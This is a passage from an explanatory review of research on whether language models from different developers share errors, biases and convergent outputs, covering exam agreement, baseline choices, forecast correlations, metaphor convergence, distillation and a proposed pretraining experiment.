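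Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, stood out by giving the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. The agreement looks like the result of a direct connection between them, or of an error in the data, because tempting wrong options can't plausibly explain it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement among 130 models with their version of a chance-corrected score, which uses the probabilities a model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is calculated from each model's average probability on the correct option, with the remaining probability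 spread evenly over the wrong options.

The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that models trained from one another within a company would not distort the result. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues found, in an analysis they describe as preliminary, that the trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, as we would expect if similar post-training contributed to it. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to make a model's errors distinctive, which is some evidence against architecture as the cause.

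### When the baseline changes

A follow-up study of both papers found that much of the excess agreement depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, went back to the two rankings that Kim and colleagues used and allowed for the difficulty of each answer option:

P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here "ability" is a property of the model, d is how easy the item is, a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The study then correlated the parts of different models' answers that this formula failed to predict. Models from different developers seemed strongly related when d was fixed at zero, but when d was free to vary, the correlations shrank considerably and some turned slightly negative.

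This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The formula estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, and Jo and colleagues show that this can hide a real resemblance. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlations looked like noise, because the formula counted any question those models all missed as hard. As they added models from other developers, some of which answered those questions correctly, the resemblance among OpenAI's models became visible.

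For the HELM models, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models are independent or are all alike in ways that only a more varied group would expose. The Hugging Face models fell into clusters that seemed to follow their origins, such as a shared family or contributor, so Jo and colleagues concluded that there is some real resemblance among them. They also prove that a flexible enough formula can explain away any agreement, so researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as difficulty and what counts as a shared tendency.

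### Shared errors in estimates and forecasts

Estimates of quantities come closer to cognitive bias. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a number nobody would know exactly, such as how many piano tuners work in a city.

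All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million in a typical model. When the true quantity was ten times larger, the models' estimates were only about three to six times larger. People's judgments of magnitude are also drawn toward the middle of the range. This tendency may not be a mistake, because someone unsure of an answer should lean toward a typical value.

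With this trend removed, two models' average errors on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič list three possible causes: shared knowledge from similar text, features of the questions, and errors in the answer key. They could mostly rule out errors in the answer key, because an audit found probable errors in 5.5 percent of the answers and removing those questions changed the average shared error by about 5 percent.

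Models' forecasts seem to agree even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The error was the predicted probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

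But every model's error on a question subtracts the same outcome, and that alone makes the errors correlate. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.25, and half the events happen. The outcome then has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's guesses have a variance of 0.0625, so

correlation of errors = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80

Two people guessing blindly would seem as alike as GPT-4o and Claude do. Real forecasts contain information, so the models' figure isn't meaningless, but it needs a better baseline than zero. In a third test by Kim and colleagues, 20 models rated how well résumés fit jobs. This test has a similar weakness because every model's error is its rating minus the same human rating.

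Spiro also compared the models' errors with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT. Across five topics, the two groups' average errors followed nearly the same pattern (r = 0.87), which he takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases. With only five topics, the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance, and both sets of errors again depend on outcomes as well as forecasts. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. This shared tendency is easier to interpret than the correlation, but it too could have come from training text or post-training.

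### The river of time

Models also respond similarly to requests that have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists with cosine similarity. Among the 25 models they report in detail, each pair's average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river.

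The similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82 are well above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for responses to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

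Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the models mostly describe time as a river. The metaphor appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 percent of the responses from 43 of the original study's models. But nobody has a reliable set of human answers to compare with these. People have likened time to a river for thousands of years, so the models may be reproducing how people write, or they may be using a narrower range of metaphors than people do.

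Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the source of this convergence. They instruction-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none about the test topics. The tuned model still strongly preferred one metaphorical image for most topics, so the preference presumably came from pretraining.

Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each topic to the tuning data. When this was the model's most common image for the topic, its share rose to between 48 and 92 percent of responses, but when it was the sixth most common, the share was only 1 to 12 percent. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still called time a river in 48 percent of its responses. The researchers conclude that tuning can amplify a preference for a metaphor but not introduce one, although in their own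 data the model did learn the odd metaphor when it was repeated five to seven times.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), however, lists seven studies that identify post-training as the main cause of less varied output. The two findings are compatible if pretraining determines which answer a model favors and post-training determines how often it gives that answer, much as Vo and colleagues found with butterflies. In that case, two developers' assistants could agree more than their base models do, even though their shared answer came from human text.

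### Why this evidence is indirect

None of these studies measures a cognitive bias, because none compares answers with and without an irrelevant feature. Calling time a river isn't an error, and a wrong answer on an exam may come from a missing fact. Two models could miss the same exam questions because they lack the same facts, yet respond quite differently to an anchor.

Direct evidence would require matched pairs of items, with and without the treatment. Researchers would record whether the treatment changed each model's answer to each item, then calculate chance-corrected agreement between models on those changes. If two models switch from the sure option to the gamble in the same scenarios and don't switch in the rest, they share something more specific than a general susceptibility to framing.

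The indirect studies are still useful as a warning, because they cover far more models and questions than any survey of cognitive bias, yet haven't settled how much of the agreement is real or where it comes from.

### What overlapping text can and can't explain

Outsiders can't check how much training text Claude, GPT and Gemini share. Even a complete list of shared documents wouldn't show whether those documents caused the models to agree, because a model doesn't simply repeat whatever is most common in its text. Fortier and colleagues report, from a preliminary analysis, that how often something appears in the pretraining text can't by itself predict which answers a model will converge on.

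Models from different developers may agree because they trained on the same pages about a famous experiment, or because their training data reflects habits that people share. Testing the models on new content can help separate these causes, since only the first kind of agreement should fade.

### Can a bias pass from one model to another?

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes several ways one model's outputs become training data for another. Developers deliberately generate large synthetic datasets, train base models on examples from finished assistants, and collect web pages that chatbots helped to write. Some of these outputs may come from other companies' models. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) mentions OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek used ChatGPT as a teacher model.

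A model can most simply pass on a bias through visible examples. If a teacher model's answers contain anchored estimates, a student model trained to imitate them may learn to anchor. A bias may also spread through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from unrelated outputs, even after researchers have filtered out every mention of the trait. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, this effect occurred in experiments only when the teacher and student shared a base model or already behaved alike.

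*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) represents each of ten traits, four about animals and six about emotions, as a direction that can be added to a model's hidden states. Adding the direction made a model better at predicting text from a teacher model with that trait, but less reliably when the direction came from a different model. Hidden transfer of traits is therefore a better explanation for agreement within a model family than for agreement between families such as Claude and Llama.

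A model (the student) that visibly imitates another (the teacher) won't necessarily match it. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can perform well and still differ substantially from its teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) studied reliance on misleading shortcuts in a dataset, which is a different kind of bias from human-like cognitive biases. Training on a teacher's outputs changed some of these shortcut biases much more than others, and sometimes made the student rely on the shortcuts more.

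DeepSeek's R1-trained Qwen and Llama models share a teacher, but the evidence that this makes their biases more alike is mixed, both on the original scores and after subtracting each bias's average. On the adjusted scores, the correlation between Qwen 32B and Llama 70B rises from −0.09 for the ordinary versions to 0.72 for the R1-trained ones, while the correlation between the smaller Qwen 7B and Llama 8B falls from 0.59 to 0.32. Alibaba's own reasoning model, QwQ-32B, correlates at 0.44 with the R1-trained Llama 70B, so training to reason may produce some of the larger pair's resemblance, whoever the teacher is.

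### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

Researchers could extend the idea of shuffling a text's numbers, which would test one explanation of anchoring, into an experiment that covers all five. They would pretrain small models on four collections:

| Collection | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A: human text written before chatbots | The starting point |
| B: different documents from the same kinds of source | Whether models need to have read the same pages |
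| C: collection A with its numbers shuffled between documents | Whether ordinary patterns of numbers teach anchoring |
| D: collection A plus the outputs of a chatbot trained to move away from anchors | Whether a teacher's unusual habit spreads |

For each of the four collections, researchers would train one design that reads text in order and one that reads it in both directions. With three random seeds for each design, this would produce 24 base models. They would keep each base model and tune two copies of it on different instruction data, for 72 models in all. Every model would answer the same new questions, including placebo pairs, and researchers would score base and tuned models the same way, using the probabilities they give to each possible answer.

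If people's writing habits cause anchoring, models trained on A and B should anchor about equally, and those trained on C should anchor less. If the similarity depends on having read the same pages, models trained on A should resemble one another more than they resemble those trained on B. If architecture is the cause, the models that read in order should anchor even on C, and clearly more than the others. If similar post-training is the cause, the base models should differ and their tuned copies should converge. A shift away from anchors in the models trained on D would have to come from the teacher, since people don't do this. If the placebo pairs move the answers as much as the anchors do, the test is faulty.

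Each condition would need more than one model, because changing the seed alone moved some scores a lot in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment. Small models may also be too weak to show some biases. Testing framing would require a different edit to the text, which is harder to design than shuffling numbers.

A version that skips pretraining would need less compute. Researchers could take open base models from three or four developers, continue training each on outputs from the same unusual teacher model, and check whether the models become more alike, both on the habit they were taught and on biases that don't appear in the outputs. This would test only one of the five explanations, but on models large enough to give meaningful answers to the questions.
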